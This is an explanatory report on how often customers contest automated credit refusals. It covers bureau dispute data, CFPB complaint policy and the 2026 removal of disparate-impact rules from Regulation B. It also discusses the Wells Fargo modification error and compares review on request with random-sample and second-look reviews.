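| Had at least one report changed after a dispute | 206 | 21% |
| Saw their credit score change as a result | 129 | 13% |
| Moved into a better risk tier | 52 | 5% |

The last row matters most to borrowers, because people in a better tier may get a cheaper car loan. For more than half of the 129 people whose scores changed, the change was fewer than 20 points, which matters mainly to someone close to a cut-off. A changed report doesn't prove the customer was right, because bureaus must also delete entries they cannot verify.

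Everyone in the study had help, so the results don't show how many of the 262 would have found the error alone. Refused applicants usually have no one to go through the file with them. They may also have more errors in their files than a random sample of consumers, because an error can cause a refusal.

A year later the researchers tried to reach the 179 participants who still had a disputed entry that the bureau had left unchanged, and interviewed 121 of them. By then, 37 accepted that the entry was correct. Of the 84 who still thought it was wrong, 38 planned to continue the dispute, 42 had decided to drop it and four were undecided. The 42 were dropping 93 possible disputes between them, 40 per cent because they considered the matter unimportant or weren't interested in pursuing it, and another 23 per cent because they didn't have the time.

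These numbers are small and rely on the interviewees' memory, but they show that people can give up even after finding an error, disputing it and being unconvinced by the answer. The bureaus' letters may have contributed. Forty-nine of the 121 said they never received notice that the entry would stay, and 29 of the 56 who remembered a notice said it contained no explanation.

### Who disputes an entry, and who complains

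In *Disputes on Consumer Credit Reports*, a study for the CFPB, Sandler (2021) used about five million anonymised credit records from one bureau to count accounts marked as disputed. A lender has to add this mark when a customer disputes an account it reported. Of the accounts opened between 2012 and 2019, 2.1 per cent of general credit cards and 0.75 per cent of car loans were marked at least once.

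These shares aren't comparable with the FTC's much higher 26 per cent, because Sandler counted individual accounts at one bureau and the FTC counted people across three. His data came from quarterly snapshots, so he also missed any dispute that the lender settled before the next snapshot. A dispute appears in the data only if the customer learns of an entry she thinks is wrong and challenges it, and the mark stays on file until a snapshot is taken. Some groups may be more likely than others to meet each of these conditions.

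Sandler found that people with disputes were generally younger than other borrowers and had much lower credit scores before opening the account. For car loans, student loans and store cards, they were about twice as likely as other borrowers to have scores below 620. In majority-Black neighbourhoods, 2.8 per cent of car loans carried a dispute mark, compared with 0.8 per cent in majority-white ones. The gap shrank but did not disappear when he took age, credit score and local income into account.

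Sandler suggests that people with low scores may have more errors to dispute, or may check their reports more often. Lenders refuse them more often, and each refusal based on a credit report comes with a notice about the free copy and the right to dispute. If he is right that these notices lead people to check, telling every refused customer what she can do may raise take-up among the people who need it most. But he measured disputes per account, and nobody knows how many errors each group had, so people with low scores could file twice as many disputes and still leave a larger share of their errors unchallenged.

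The marked accounts had also been in the bureau's files for a long time before the first mark, on average 856 days for a car loan and 767 for a credit card. The errors may be more recent, since a lender may have reported an account correctly for two years and then wrongly recorded a payment as late. If an error was that old, other lenders could have relied on it in the meantime.

According to the CFPB's *Consumer complaints throughout the credit life cycle, by demographic characteristics* (2021), richer areas complained more about getting a loan, the stage at which the lending decision is made. Poorer areas and areas with more minority residents complained more about credit reports and the handling of overdue debts. Areas with the highest share of white residents complained about getting a loan at more than twice the rate of areas with the highest share of Black residents.

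These figures don't show that refused Black applicants are less likely to complain. The CFPB divided complaints by the number of residents, and people in richer areas may apply for more loans, especially mortgages. Mortgages drove a large rise in such complaints in 2020. The CFPB also knew where people lived but not their own race or income. To find out who contests a refusal, a researcher would have to divide each group's complaints by its number of refusals, which lenders have.

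### Two comparisons from outside banking

American health insurers publish more about their refusals than banks do. A 2024 regulation widened their duty to report on prior authorization, the insurer's approval that a doctor must get before certain treatments, according to *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* by KFF, a US health policy research organisation. The table combines that page's companion figures for 2025, as listed in Becker's Payer Issues' *Where prior authorization stands* (2026), with two earlier KFF analyses, *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* and *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*.

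| Type of insurance | What the insurer refused | Year | Share of refusals appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace plans, which people buy for themselves | Payment of a claim | 2024 | Under 1% | 34% |
| Medicare Advantage, private plans mainly for people over 65 | Prior authorization | 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7%, in full or in part |
| Medicare Advantage | Prior authorization | 2025 | Rare | 67% |
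| Medicaid managed care, for people on low incomes | Prior authorization | 2025 | Rare | 47% |
| Marketplace plans | Prior authorization | 2025 | Rare | 43% |

Multiplying the share of refusals that were appealed by the share of appeals that succeeded gives the proportion of refusals reversed on appeal. In Medicare Advantage in 2024 it was about 9%. For marketplace claims it was less than 0.4%, although a third of the people who appealed won.

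We would expect a smaller share of customers to ask for a review when a bank refuses a small loan than when an insurer refuses medical treatment. A patient who needs treatment has more reason to persist than someone refused a £500 loan, and a doctor can often help her appeal. She also cannot easily change insurers halfway through an illness, whereas the borrower can try another bank the same evening. On the other hand, asking a bank for a review may take only a click, and many patients find an insurance appeal much harder.

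The other comparison is with property tax. In the United States, a local assessor estimates each home's value, increasingly with the help of an algorithm, and the owner pays tax on that value but can appeal if she thinks it is too high. Owners of expensive homes file a disproportionate share of the appeals, according to *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), since they have more tax at stake and probably more resources for the procedure. Successful appeals lower the values of overestimated expensive homes, while overestimated cheap homes keep their wrong values. This can make the assessments more accurate overall but less fair, because owners of cheaper homes already tend to pay tax on a larger share of their homes' value.

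Liu (2026), in *Fairness Drift*, found the same pattern in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. Appeal filings and the gains from appeals rose steeply with home value. In 2021 the county's new assessor applied a machine-learning model with richer data to Chicago. This removed about half of the relative overassessment of cheaper homes, without their owners having to file anything. In Liu's illustration, the owner of a $200,000 home would save about $660 a year compared with the owner of a $543,000 home. Appeals did not undo this improvement, since the estimates were nearly the same when Liu used the values after appeals.

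If borrowers behave like homeowners, a bank will hear mostly from people it has refused large loans, and someone who needed £500 for a car repair will be less likely to ask for a review. The comparison is imperfect, because a homeowner can compare the figure she receives with what similar houses sell for, while a refused borrower often has nothing to compare the decision with. The tax at stake also rises with the price of the house, but a small loan can matter more to a poor customer than a large one does to a rich customer.

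### Why people do not ask

Some customers do not know that software made the decision. The Greek motorbike buyer found out only because bank employees told him. The Consumer Credit Directive's notice about automated processing should help if customers who are refused credit read it.

Others do not know that they can ask, or how. Lyons and colleagues cite reports on American state governments that used algorithms without telling people of a decision, explaining it properly or giving them enough information about how to appeal. Those people could sue, but some did not because of the cost, the time or ignorance of their rights. The paper also cites a survey of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed against the removal of content. Many of those 230 had received no instructions, and some never got an answer.

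Customers who know about the right may still not ask for a review because they expect to lose. Lloyds Bank's warning that it is unlikely to change a decision without new information is honest, but it may put off someone whose proof is already in the bank's files, like the Leipzig bus driver with his payslip. General distrust may also discourage requests. A newsletter by the law firm Ballard Spahr mentions research by Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, in which about 75 per cent of consumers worried that AI could treat them unfairly in financial services and only 8 per cent thought that current laws protected them adequately. People who think the law is weak may not bother to use it, although the research did not test this.

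The most sensible reason not to ask for a review is that another lender may approve the loan. A new online application can take ten minutes, while a bank in the EU has a month to answer a request for review. If the bus driver sends his payslip to a second lender whose software reads it correctly, he has his loan by the evening. But the first lender never learns of its mistake and may go on misreading payslips.

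Applying elsewhere works less well when the error is in the credit bureau's record. Every lender that uses that bureau will see the same false figure for the cardholder with the missing credit limit. After the third refusal, she may suspect her record and ask for a review. Lenders may therefore hear more about errors in bureau data than about their own errors, because customers can escape a lender's own errors by going to a competitor.

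### What a high overturn rate means

The share of contested decisions that reviewers change does not show what share of uncontested decisions is wrong. The Berlin and Hamburg customers complained because they knew that their credit was good, and people like them probably have stronger cases than the average refused applicant. Suppose our lender reverses 60 of the 150 contested refusals, an overturn rate of 40 per cent. The other 2,850 refusals could include 1,140 wrong ones if the same rate applied to them, or 57 if only 2 per cent were wrong.

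The overturn rate among customers who ask for a review could also be lower than it would be among the rest, because applicants with the strongest cases may have gone to another lender and some customers do not know that their file contains a wrong entry.

The health insurance figures don't show which effect is stronger. If the people with the best cases appealed first, success rates should fall as more people appeal. In 2024, Medicare Advantage had more appeals than the marketplace plans and a higher success rate. But the insurers and the kinds of refusal were different, and an insurer may approve a treatment on appeal only because the doctor has since sent a missing document.

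The rate also depends on how willing the company is to change its decisions. Credit bureaus must respond to complaints sent through the CFPB and report whether they gave relief, such as correcting an entry. Experian gave relief in nearly 20 per cent of complaints in 2024 and in less than 1 per cent in 2025, according to ProPublica's *Lawmakers Demand Answers About Growing Number of Unfixed Mistakes on Credit Reports* (2026). TransUnion's relief rate had roughly halved by October 2025. Equifax, the third large bureau, had no similar decline. It had settled with the CFPB at the start of 2025 over how it handled disputes.

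The bureaus have said that many recent complaints are illegitimate, and that credit repair firms, which charge customers to challenge negative entries, file a large number of them. A large increase in baseless complaints would lower the rate, and could account for TransUnion's decline, since total complaints to the CFPB roughly doubled between 2024 and 2025. It is unlikely to account for Experian's decline, because if Experian had kept correcting as many entries as before, its complaints would have had to increase about twentyfold to bring the rate from 20 per cent to 1. Experian more likely became stricter, which can make a company appear to make fewer mistakes.

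Relief may also be unequal. The CFPB's 2021 brief cites a study by Charlotte Haendler and Rawley Heimer of complaints from 2014 to early 2020. They found that companies were less likely to pay compensation when a complaint came from an area with low incomes and a high share of African American residents. They found no major differences in complaint rates between these areas and others, so an overall overturn rate could hide large differences in what customers get when they ask.

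### The CFPB stops publishing complaint narratives

Outsiders have relied heavily on the CFPB's public complaint database to learn what goes wrong at American lenders. Complaints rose from 1.6 million in 2023 to 3.2 million in 2024 and 6.6 million in 2025, according to Berry (2026), in *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives*. More than four million of the 2025 complaints were about credit bureaus. The totals are a poor measure of how many customers ask for a review, because one person may complain about several companies and credit repair firms file complaints in bulk.

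In June 2026 the CFPB announced changes to how it handles complaints, chiefly those about credit reports. It argued that abuse, inconsistent practices and the volume of complaints had undermined the process, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Announces Major Overhaul of Consumer Complaint System* (2026). On 14 August it stopped publishing complaint narratives, which are customers' own accounts of what happened. Until then, it had published them whenever the customer agreed.

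The CFPB said it stopped publishing complaint narratives because it does not verify them, they present only one side, and they come from a "less-than-representative sample" of customers. It also said that publishing them misled consumers and needlessly harmed companies' reputations. National Law Review's *CFPB Ends Publication of Consumer Complaint Narratives and Data Visualizations* (2026) adds that many in the industry thought the public took any complaint on a government website to be true, even when the customer had named the wrong company. Ruth Susswein of the advocacy group Consumer Action replied that hiding the details would let problems grow, according to the National Consumer Law Center's press release *Trump Administration Removes Consumer Reports from Public Database*.

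The CFPB is right that complaints are not a representative sample. They come only from customers who complain, just as an overturn rate covers only customers who ask for a review, so they are a poor basis for estimating a bank's error rate. But a few complaints can be enough to reveal a problem. In ProPublica's *The Federal Agency That's Supposed to Protect Consumers*, a data reporter describes how complaints helped point to a tribe in Wisconsin whose lending business charged annual rates of 600 per cent or more. The tribe later settled a lawsuit by Minnesota's attorney general, denying the allegations but agreeing to stop lending in the state and to forgive outstanding loans there.

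The CFPB will continue to collect complaints and pass them to other regulators, and the law still requires it to keep the database. It has moved the narratives already published to an online reading room. Researchers will mainly lose the customer's own description, which is often the useful part of a complaint about an automated refusal. A category such as "problem getting a loan" doesn't show whether software made the decision, whether the lender offered a review, or whether an employee opened the payslip.

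## Which errors can customers not see?

Many customers never ask for a review because nothing about the decision looks wrong to them. A refusal may sound plausible, or a loan may cost more than it should without the customer noticing. A better explanation reveals some of these errors, mainly those caused by a wrong entry in the customer's file. It helps much less when the file is accurate and the mistake is in the model, a rule or the program.

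### Refusals that sound right

A warehouse worker in Leeds applies for £6,000, and the bank refuses him because of two late payments last year. He did pay late twice, so he accepts the refusal. But suppose the bank's model estimates that 88 per cent of people like him repay, when the true figure is 94. If a repaid loan earns £300 and a defaulted one loses £3,000, as in the earlier example, the bank expects to lose £9,600 on a hundred such loans but would in fact make £10,200, so the refusal was a mistake even by the bank's own standard.

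The bank doesn't find out either, because someone who never got the loan can't repay it or default on it. Suppose the bank looks back after two years at a month in which it received 10,000 applications:

| Applicants | Number | Repaid | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 7,000 | 6,790 | 210 |
| Refused | 3,000 | Unknown | Unknown |

The bank can report that 3 per cent of its loans went bad, but it has no such figure for the 3,000 applicants it refused. If 2,100 of them would have repaid, refusing the group was sensible, because 70 per cent is far below the 91 per cent at which the bank breaks even. If 2,820 would have repaid, or 94 per cent, the bank gave up a profit on the group, but its accounts look the same as in the first case.

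A scorecard's mistake can also carry over into the next model. When a scorecard refuses most freelancers, the bank has few freelancers' repayments to study. If the modeller then uses reject inference and assumes that refused freelancers would have defaulted as often as the old scorecard predicted, the new scorecard repeats the old one's mistake.

The warehouse worker can't settle the matter himself. He may be sure that he would have repaid, but most people who default presumably expected to repay too. Even if another lender gives him the money and he repays it all, one repaid loan is about as consistent with a repayment rate of 88 per cent as with 94 per cent. A fuller explanation would accurately tell him how much the late payments lowered his score, but it would help him only if the bank had recorded something wrongly, as happened to the Leipzig bus driver.

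### A loan at the wrong price, and an offer nobody makes

A woman in Manchester borrows £6,000 over four years at 14.9 per cent. She would have got 9.9 per cent if the software had not counted a card debt she had already paid off. The mistake costs her about £13 a month, or £630 over the whole term. She is glad to have the money, and the higher rate doesn't seem odd to her, because British lenders have to give their advertised representative rate to only 51 per cent of the customers who take the loan.

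A better explanation would work well here. If the offer included the line "outstanding card debt: £3,400", the customer would probably notice the error. But the lender would have to put that line in every offer, because a customer who has been approved has little reason to ask how the lender reached its decision.

Customers who never receive an offer get no explanation of why they were left out. Suppose a lender's software picks 50,000 people to receive an offer of a cheap car loan. The others haven't applied, so the lender hasn't refused them and doesn't owe them a notice. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) expects lenders to show their best products to selected audiences and steer other people towards costlier loans. In *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, it argues that a recent change to the American rules makes this easier.

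These rules forbid lenders to discourage people from applying because of their race, sex or another protected characteristic. They used to cover a lender's "acts or practices" as well as its words. Since 21 July 2026 they have covered only statements, including images, and encouraging one group does not count as discouraging people outside the intended audience. The CFPB made the change so that consumers' negative impressions would not be enough for a violation. NCLC's forecast comes from an advocacy group, which itself notes that older civil rights statutes still prohibit intentional racial discrimination. But a person can use those statutes only after discovering that somebody else got a better offer.

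### A loan that the bank should have refused

A parcel courier applies for a loan in January and uploads his December payslip, which shows £2,700 because of Christmas overtime. He earns £1,900 in an ordinary month. The software treats the overtime as regular pay and approves £6,000, and he takes the approval as a sign that the bank has checked he can afford the loan. By April he is behind with the instalments.

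He had little reason to object in January, when objecting would have lost him the loan. If the bank had written "we assumed a regular income of £2,700", he could have seen the error but might still have kept quiet. An explanation therefore makes a wrong approval visible but doesn't make the customer much more likely to request a review. British law takes some account of this by letting a borrower complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service that a lender should not have lent to him. He must normally complain within six years or, if later, within three years of when he knew, or should have known, that he had grounds to complain.

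The bank does learn what happened to the loans it granted, but this can mislead it. A borrower may default because he lost a job that was secure when he applied. Another may pay every instalment only by skipping meals or borrowing from his sister. The bank records him as a good account and trains its next model on that record, so the model rates such loans as safe.

### A pattern across a group

Suppose a lender, like the bank that refused the nurse, refuses anyone who has moved house in the past six months. Of 1,000 white and 1,000 Black applicants who are equally likely to repay, the rule excludes 80 white applicants and 200 Black applicants. All 280 get a letter giving the true reason, but they can't tell from it that the rule excludes Black applicants two and a half times as often. A more detailed letter would not help, because the pattern appears only when somebody compares the groups.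 The lender may not see it either. American lenders generally aren't allowed to ask applicants their race except on home loans, so a lender that wants to check has to estimate it, for instance from surnames and addresses.

American lawyers call this disparate impact, which means that a rule neutral on its face disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification. In disparate treatment, the lender treats people differently because of the protected characteristic itself. Under the CFPB's old commentary on Regulation B, a practice with a disparate impact could be unlawful even if the lender meant no harm. The lender could defend the practice by showing that it met a legitimate business need that less harmful means could not meet as well. In our example, the lender would say that the rule prevents fraud, and the applicants could answer that an identity check on recent movers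 would prevent it just as well.

Regulation B had contained this "effects test" since 1977. The CFPB removed it effective 21 July 2026, and the regulation now provides that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) does not include the test. A lender still breaks the law if it deliberately uses a neutral criterion as a stand-in for race or another protected characteristic. On the CFPB's reading, the rule about recent movers is illegal if the lender adopted it to keep Black applicants out, but legal under ECOA if the lender never considered its effect.

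The CFPB relied mainly on the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, partly because that law forbids lenders and landlords to "otherwise make unavailable" a home, which describes a result. ECOA makes it unlawful to "discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of race, sex and other characteristics, and contains no such phrase. In *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the agency acknowledged that congressional committee reports from the 1970s supported the effects test, but gave the statute's text more weight. It also feared that lenders would consider race when writing their policies, to avoid being sued, and would hold back new methods that might widen access to credit.

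Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it. Consumer advocates pointed out that the Supreme Court used the phrase "on the basis of" in *Griggs*, the 1971 employment case that established disparate impact, three years before Congress put the same words into ECOA. They added that ECOA requires courts to consider how far a violation was intentional when setting punitive damages, which implies that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB replied that intent comes in degrees, including reckless disregard for the law. Opponents also noted that Congress had rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited ECOA to intentional discrimination, and that the CFPB had given no example of a lender that considered race to avoid liability.

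The textual argument for the change is serious, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have accepted such claims, with little analysis of the Act's wording, and two have assumed without deciding that they are allowed. The practical argument for the change is weaker where software makes the decisions. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026), lenders will now face claims only where there is evidence of intentional bias, such as emails. A model can pick up a substitute for race from its training data without anyone writing such an email.

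The lender in our example refuses every recent mover, so it never learns how many of them would have repaid. An industry commenter argued that lenders already have every incentive to lend to all creditworthy borrowers and to drop rules that needlessly exclude them, but a lender can act on that incentive only if it knows whom it is needlessly excluding.

### Where disparate impact still counts

The change will mainly affect credit cards, car loans, personal loans and some business credit, according to lawyers writing for Consumer Finance Monitor, who welcomed the rule. It does not affect the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages and other loans secured on a home. The Federal Trade Commission, which also enforces consumer law against some lenders, has abandoned disparate impact too, a Ballard Spahr newsletter reported in August.

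Fair housing groups sued the CFPB in Washington on 27 May 2026, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Housing Groups Sue To Block CFPB’s ECOA Overhaul* (2026). The plaintiffs include the National Fair Housing Alliance and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI. The Alliance's president, Lisa Rice, argues that neither the statute nor the court decisions had changed. The plaintiffs claim that the rule contradicts ECOA, that 32 days was too short for comments, and that the CFPB's acting director had no authority to serve. Mayer Brown (2026) describes a further claim that the agency ignored the money firms had spent on products and programmes to address disparate impact, so some of the plaintiffs have a commercial interest in the old rule. This interest doesn't weaken their other complaint that creditors now need one set of compliance rules for mortgages and another for everything else.

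The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case continues. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the written arguments will run into January 2027, so lenders can rely on the new rule at least until then. Since courts decide for themselves what a statute means, a judge in another case could also find that ECOA still covers disparate impact.

State law fills part of the gap. New Jersey's regulations expressly apply disparate impact to lending, although the Mortgage Bankers Association has sued over them, according to a September newsletter from Ballard Spahr. An Illinois law passed on 31 July 2026 takes effect on 1 January 2027. Orrick's *Illinois expands state disparate-impact liability to lending and credit decisions* (2026) explains that a financial institution may then use a criterion with a discriminatory effect only if it needs the criterion for a substantial,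 legitimate purpose that no other practice could serve. The law does not define "financial institution", so Consumer Finance Monitor's *Illinois Enacts Disparate Impact Standard for Credit Decisions* (2026) expects disputes over whether it covers online lenders that are not banks. It does cover anyone who offers credit cards to the public.

One commenter told the CFPB that banks would hardly change their compliance programmes, because states and private plaintiffs could still bring disparate-impact claims. That is plausible for a bank that lends in New Jersey and Illinois. A car lender that operates only in states without a disparate-impact rule has much less reason to check. In the EU, the equivalent is called indirect discrimination, and the law still prohibits it on grounds of race and sex in access to services.

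Reviewing the 280 refusals one at a time would never have uncovered the pattern. The disparate impact doctrine mattered because it gave lenders a legal reason to compare groups, but federal regulators no longer give them that reason for many American consumer loans.

### Blocks that the bank may not fully explain

In the earlier account-block example, a bank's software mistook a sister's repayment of €7,000 for fraud. Suppose this happened in the United States with $7,000. American banks must report certain suspicious transactions to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). They may not show the customer the report or reveal that it exists, because a warning could help a criminal and endanger the employee who filed it.

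Many banks seem to have read this duty of secrecy too broadly. After banks and others asked for clarification, FinCEN and four banking regulators issued the *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* on 2 September 2026. Under the statement, the secrecy does not cover the facts behind a report. A bank may discuss the date, the amount and the parties to a transfer. It may also tell a customer that it has restricted her account because of suspected fraud, and ask her where the money came from. It may do so even if a well-informed customer could guess from the facts that the bank has filed a report. *Talk to Your Customers* (2026), on the law-firm blog Subject to Inquiry, concludes that banks can probably tell customers more than some had thought.

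With that information, the woman can see what the bank has misunderstood and send her sister's messages about the loan. She still can't find out whether the bank has reported her, so she can't ask it to correct the report. The statement also allows banks to discuss the underlying facts with other banks, and a second bank might turn her away over a transfer she thought she had explained.

The statement permits banks to talk to customers but does not oblige them to. Employees may commit an offence by saying too much but break no secrecy rule by saying too little, so some banks will probably keep sending vague letters. Some vagueness is reasonable, because a money launderer who learns which transfer raised the alarm can arrange the next one differently. But this hardly justifies refusing to ask a customer what a payment was for.

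European banks are under a similar ban on telling customers about such reports, and national laws can limit the GDPR's right of access where it would harm an investigation. The AI Act's high-risk rules don't help customers either, because they have an exception for fraud detection. A better explanation can therefore expose a misread transfer, but not an error in a secret report that the customer may not know exists.

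### One fault in hundreds of files: Wells Fargo

In August 2018 the American bank Wells Fargo disclosed in its quarterly report that a calculation error in its software had affected homeowners facing foreclosure. The bank used the software to decide whether to change the terms of a mortgage so that a struggling borrower could keep paying. About 625 customers who qualified for a change were refused one or never offered one, and about 400 of them lost their homes. The bank set aside $8 million for compensation, an average of $12,800 per affected customer.

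Three months later, after a wider review, the bank raised the figures to about 870 customers and 545 foreclosures. The related errors concerned the maximum lawyers' fees allowed in a foreclosure and affected accounts between March 2010 and April 2018. In a December 2022 order that covered many other practices, the CFPB put the number of wrongly denied modifications in the thousands. It also found that the bank had known about the problem for years before dealing with it.

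The borrowers could hardly have known about the mistake. They could check their income, their arrears and perhaps the value of the house, but the mistake was in a figure that the bank supplied and that had no obvious connection with them. A borrower who had missed several payments would also find a refusal believable. Borrowers who never got an offer had no decision to question.

An appeal under the CFPB's mortgage servicing rules, which borrowers could make from January 2014, would probably not have helped either, because an employee who put the same details into the same software would have got the same answer. Wells Fargo said it found the error in an internal review of the software. The bank corrected the original error in October 2015 but did not disclose it publicly until almost three years later.

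A more detailed refusal letter might have exposed the fault by listing the assumed lawyers' fees next to the permitted maximum. Few homeowners would have compared the two, but a housing adviser who saw letters from a dozen clients might have. Unlike the warehouse worker's refusal, the bank's miscalculation could be proved by somebody with the right figures.

### What only the customer knows

Defenders of review on request can reply that customers know things about themselves that no check by the bank would find. This argument is strong in some of these cases but very weak in others.

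| Error | What the customer can add | What she can't know from her own case |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible refusal | Why she paid late, or income the form did not ask about | How often people like her repay |
| Loan at too high a price | That she has paid off the card | The rate she would have got on correct data |
| Wrong approval | That the payslip included Christmas overtime | Whether the bank relied on that payslip |
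| Pattern across a group | Why she moved house | How many people in other groups the rule excludes |
| Account block | That the transfer came from her sister, and why | Whether the bank has reported her |
| Software fault | Nothing that bears on the fault | Which figures the software uses |

The hospital patient is the best example for defenders of review on request. An employee who picks her file for a sample review finds two late payments, confirms that they were recorded correctly and upholds the refusal, since only she can tell him about the hospital. Similarly, the sister's transfer looks like a suspicious payment until someone explains it. A bank that dropped review on request and relied on its own checks would lose this information.

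The bank still has to judge whether what the customer says is true. A fraudster whose account the bank has blocked will also claim that the money came from his sister, and a borrower who forgot to pay can invent an illness. Documents settle many such cases, but a reviewer who believes every story will approve some loans he should refuse.

A customer also has to know which facts about her life matter to the bank. The woman in Manchester knows she has paid off her card but doesn't think to mention it, because nobody has told her that the bank counts the card as a debt. The courier knows about his overtime but doesn't want to raise it. The bank could get most of these facts before it decides, by asking the courier whether £2,700 is his usual pay, showing the woman the debts it has counted, and inviting the hospital patient to explain the late payments. None of this would have helped the Wells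 Fargo borrowers, because no fact they could offer would have revealed the error.

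## How much does review on request correct, and what finds the rest?

In the example below, review on request corrects about one wrong refusal in forty. Most of the others go uncorrected because few wrongly refused applicants ask for a review, so increasing requests would help much more than improving the reviewers. The remaining errors are found only if the bank, a regulator or a consumer body looks for them.

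### One wrong refusal in forty

The share of wrong refusals that review on request corrects is the product of three chances:

*share corrected* = *s* × *a* × *w*

Here *s* is the chance that a wrongly refused applicant suspects an error, *a* is the chance that she then asks for a review, and *w* is the chance that the reviewer overturns the refusal after that request. A refusal counts as wrong if the lender's own policy, applied to the correct facts, would not have led to it.

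The inputs in this example are all invented. Suppose a lender refuses 30,000 applicants in a year, 1,500 of them (5 per cent) wrongly. If 40 per cent of the wrongly refused suspect an error, and one in ten of those 600 people asks for a review, the lender gets 60 justified requests. If its reviewers recognise 60 per cent of those, 36 people get their loans, which is 2.4 per cent of the 1,500.

Some people whom the lender rightly refused will also ask for a review. If 1 per cent of them do, they add 285 requests, bringing the total to 345. The take-up rate is a little over 1 per cent, close to the share of denied claims that Americans with marketplace health insurance appeal. The overturn rate is 36 out of 345, or about 10 per cent, which is twice the true error rate. A manager who applied the overturn rate to all 30,000 refusals would expect 3,000 wrong ones, while one who looked only at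 the 36 reversals might conclude that the software hardly ever fails.

Because the three chances are multiplied, the smallest has the most room for improvement. The number of corrections would rise from 36 to 60 if reviewers were perfect, to 90 if every wrongly refused applicant suspected the error, or to 360 if everyone who suspected an error asked for a review.

### The same hours spent on a random sample

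The lender could instead have the same reviewers check 345 refusals picked at random. About 17 of them would be wrong, and the reviewers would correct about 10. Review on request does better in this example because 4 per cent of wrongly refused people ask for a review, compared with 1 per cent of rightly refused people. For the same number of files, it corrects more errors than a random sample whenever wrongly refused people are more likely to ask than the others, provided the reviewers are equally good at both tasks. The table shows how the results change with different inputs.

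| Change to the example | Requests | Corrected on request | Corrected in a random sample of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 345 | 36 | 10 |
| The refusal letter prints the recorded data, so 80 per cent of the wrongly refused suspect an error | 405 | 72 | 12 |
| A one-click form leads half of those who suspect an error to ask, and 5 per cent of the rightly refused | 1,725 | 180 | 52 |
| The errors are hard to notice, so only 4 per cent of the wrongly refused suspect one | 291 | 4 | 9 |

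The one-click form corrects five times as many refusals as the original arrangement and takes five times the staff time, about 860 hours instead of 170 at half an hour per file. In the last row, people who ask for a review are less likely to have been wrongly refused than those who don't, so the lender would correct more refusals by reviewing the same number of files chosen at random.

A random sample also gives the lender an estimate of its error rate, which requests can't provide. In the example, reviewers reverse 3 per cent of the sampled refusals. The lender can measure how many errors reviewers miss by including files with planted mistakes. If they catch 60 per cent of those, the lender can estimate the true error rate at 5 per cent. With only 345 files, the plausible range is about 2 to 8 per cent, or 600 to 2,400 wrong refusals a year. Although this estimate is rough, 36 reversals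 are a small share of even the lowest figure. The sample can also include approvals and prices, which customers seldom contest.

However, reviewers working on a sample don't have the customer's explanation, such as the hospital patient's letter, so they may recognise fewer errors. If they recognised only 30 per cent, they would correct five refusals instead of ten, and would need to review 2,400 files to correct as many as review on request does.

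### A second look near the cut-off

A bank can have an employee re-examine every refusal close to the cut-off, such as those with scores from 570 to 599, instead of a random sample. Lenders call this a second look. It is a prior review if the employee finishes before the refusal goes out, and a sample review if the employee looks afterwards.

American mortgage lenders have long taken a second look at applications that fail the first assessment, to guard against discrimination. US regulators had come to expect this by 1994, according to the abstract of that year's *Give denied loans a second look* in ABA Banking Journal. Compliance Cohort, a training site, reports in *Second Review of Adverse Action Notices* that second reviewers often just agree with the refusal. It advises them to ask whether the bank could have made the loan in another way, or whether another lender would have made it.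 In *Opportunity for Co-borrowers w/insuff credit*, a discussion on a forum for bank compliance staff, Rocky P (2017) recommends comparing refused files with similar approved ones. If the bank refused someone with a score of 590 and approved someone with 580, the file should record why.

In a later thread on the same forum, *Second Review of Denied Loans* (Witmer and Rocky P, 2019), Witmer argues that a fully automated lender does not need to review refusals for fair lending, because the software treats like cases alike. Automation does remove the inconsistency of loan officers, but software can also treat like cases differently. The Leipzig bus driver was refused because the software misread a payslip, while a colleague on the same pay would have got the loan if the software had read their payslip correctly.

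The best evidence on second looks comes from a 2004 experiment in South Africa, reported in Karlan and Zinman's *Expanding Credit Access* (2008). They worked with a lender that offered four-month loans at 200 per cent a year and suspected its branches were too strict. Loan officers in eight branches approved 1,405 new applicants and sorted the rest into 705 hopeless cases and 787 marginal ones. For 325 of the marginal applicants, picked at random, the computer then displayed the word "approve". The officers' pay depended partly on repayment, and they granted only 53 per cent of these applications, or 172 loans.

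Of those 172 borrowers, 71.5 per cent repaid in full, compared with 76.4 per cent of the customers the officers had approved at once. The extra loans still appear to have been profitable, though much less so. Six to twelve months later, the applicants chosen for a second look were 11 percentage points more likely to have a job than the marginal applicants who had stayed refused, and their households were less likely to have gone hungry. They reported somewhat more stress, but their credit scores were no lower after two years.

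This is good evidence that a lender's staff can find worthwhile borrowers among the people they have just refused. But the staff were following a computer instruction to approve, which is a stronger push than a request to look again. The interest rate was also high enough to cover losses that would ruin an ordinary lender. In the earlier example, where one default cancels the profit on ten good loans, a lender needs about 91 per cent of borrowers to repay to break even.

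If software does the second review, it needs information that the first decision did not use. *AI-BAAM* (2025), a paper on scoring small Malaysian firms from their bank statements, applied a scorecard built on approved applicants to 264 refused ones. It rated 256 of them high risk, eight medium and none low. This shows only that the scorecard agreed with the earlier decisions, because nobody knows whether any of the 264 would have repaid. The paper nevertheless treats it as evidence that the refusals were based on data and not arbitrary.

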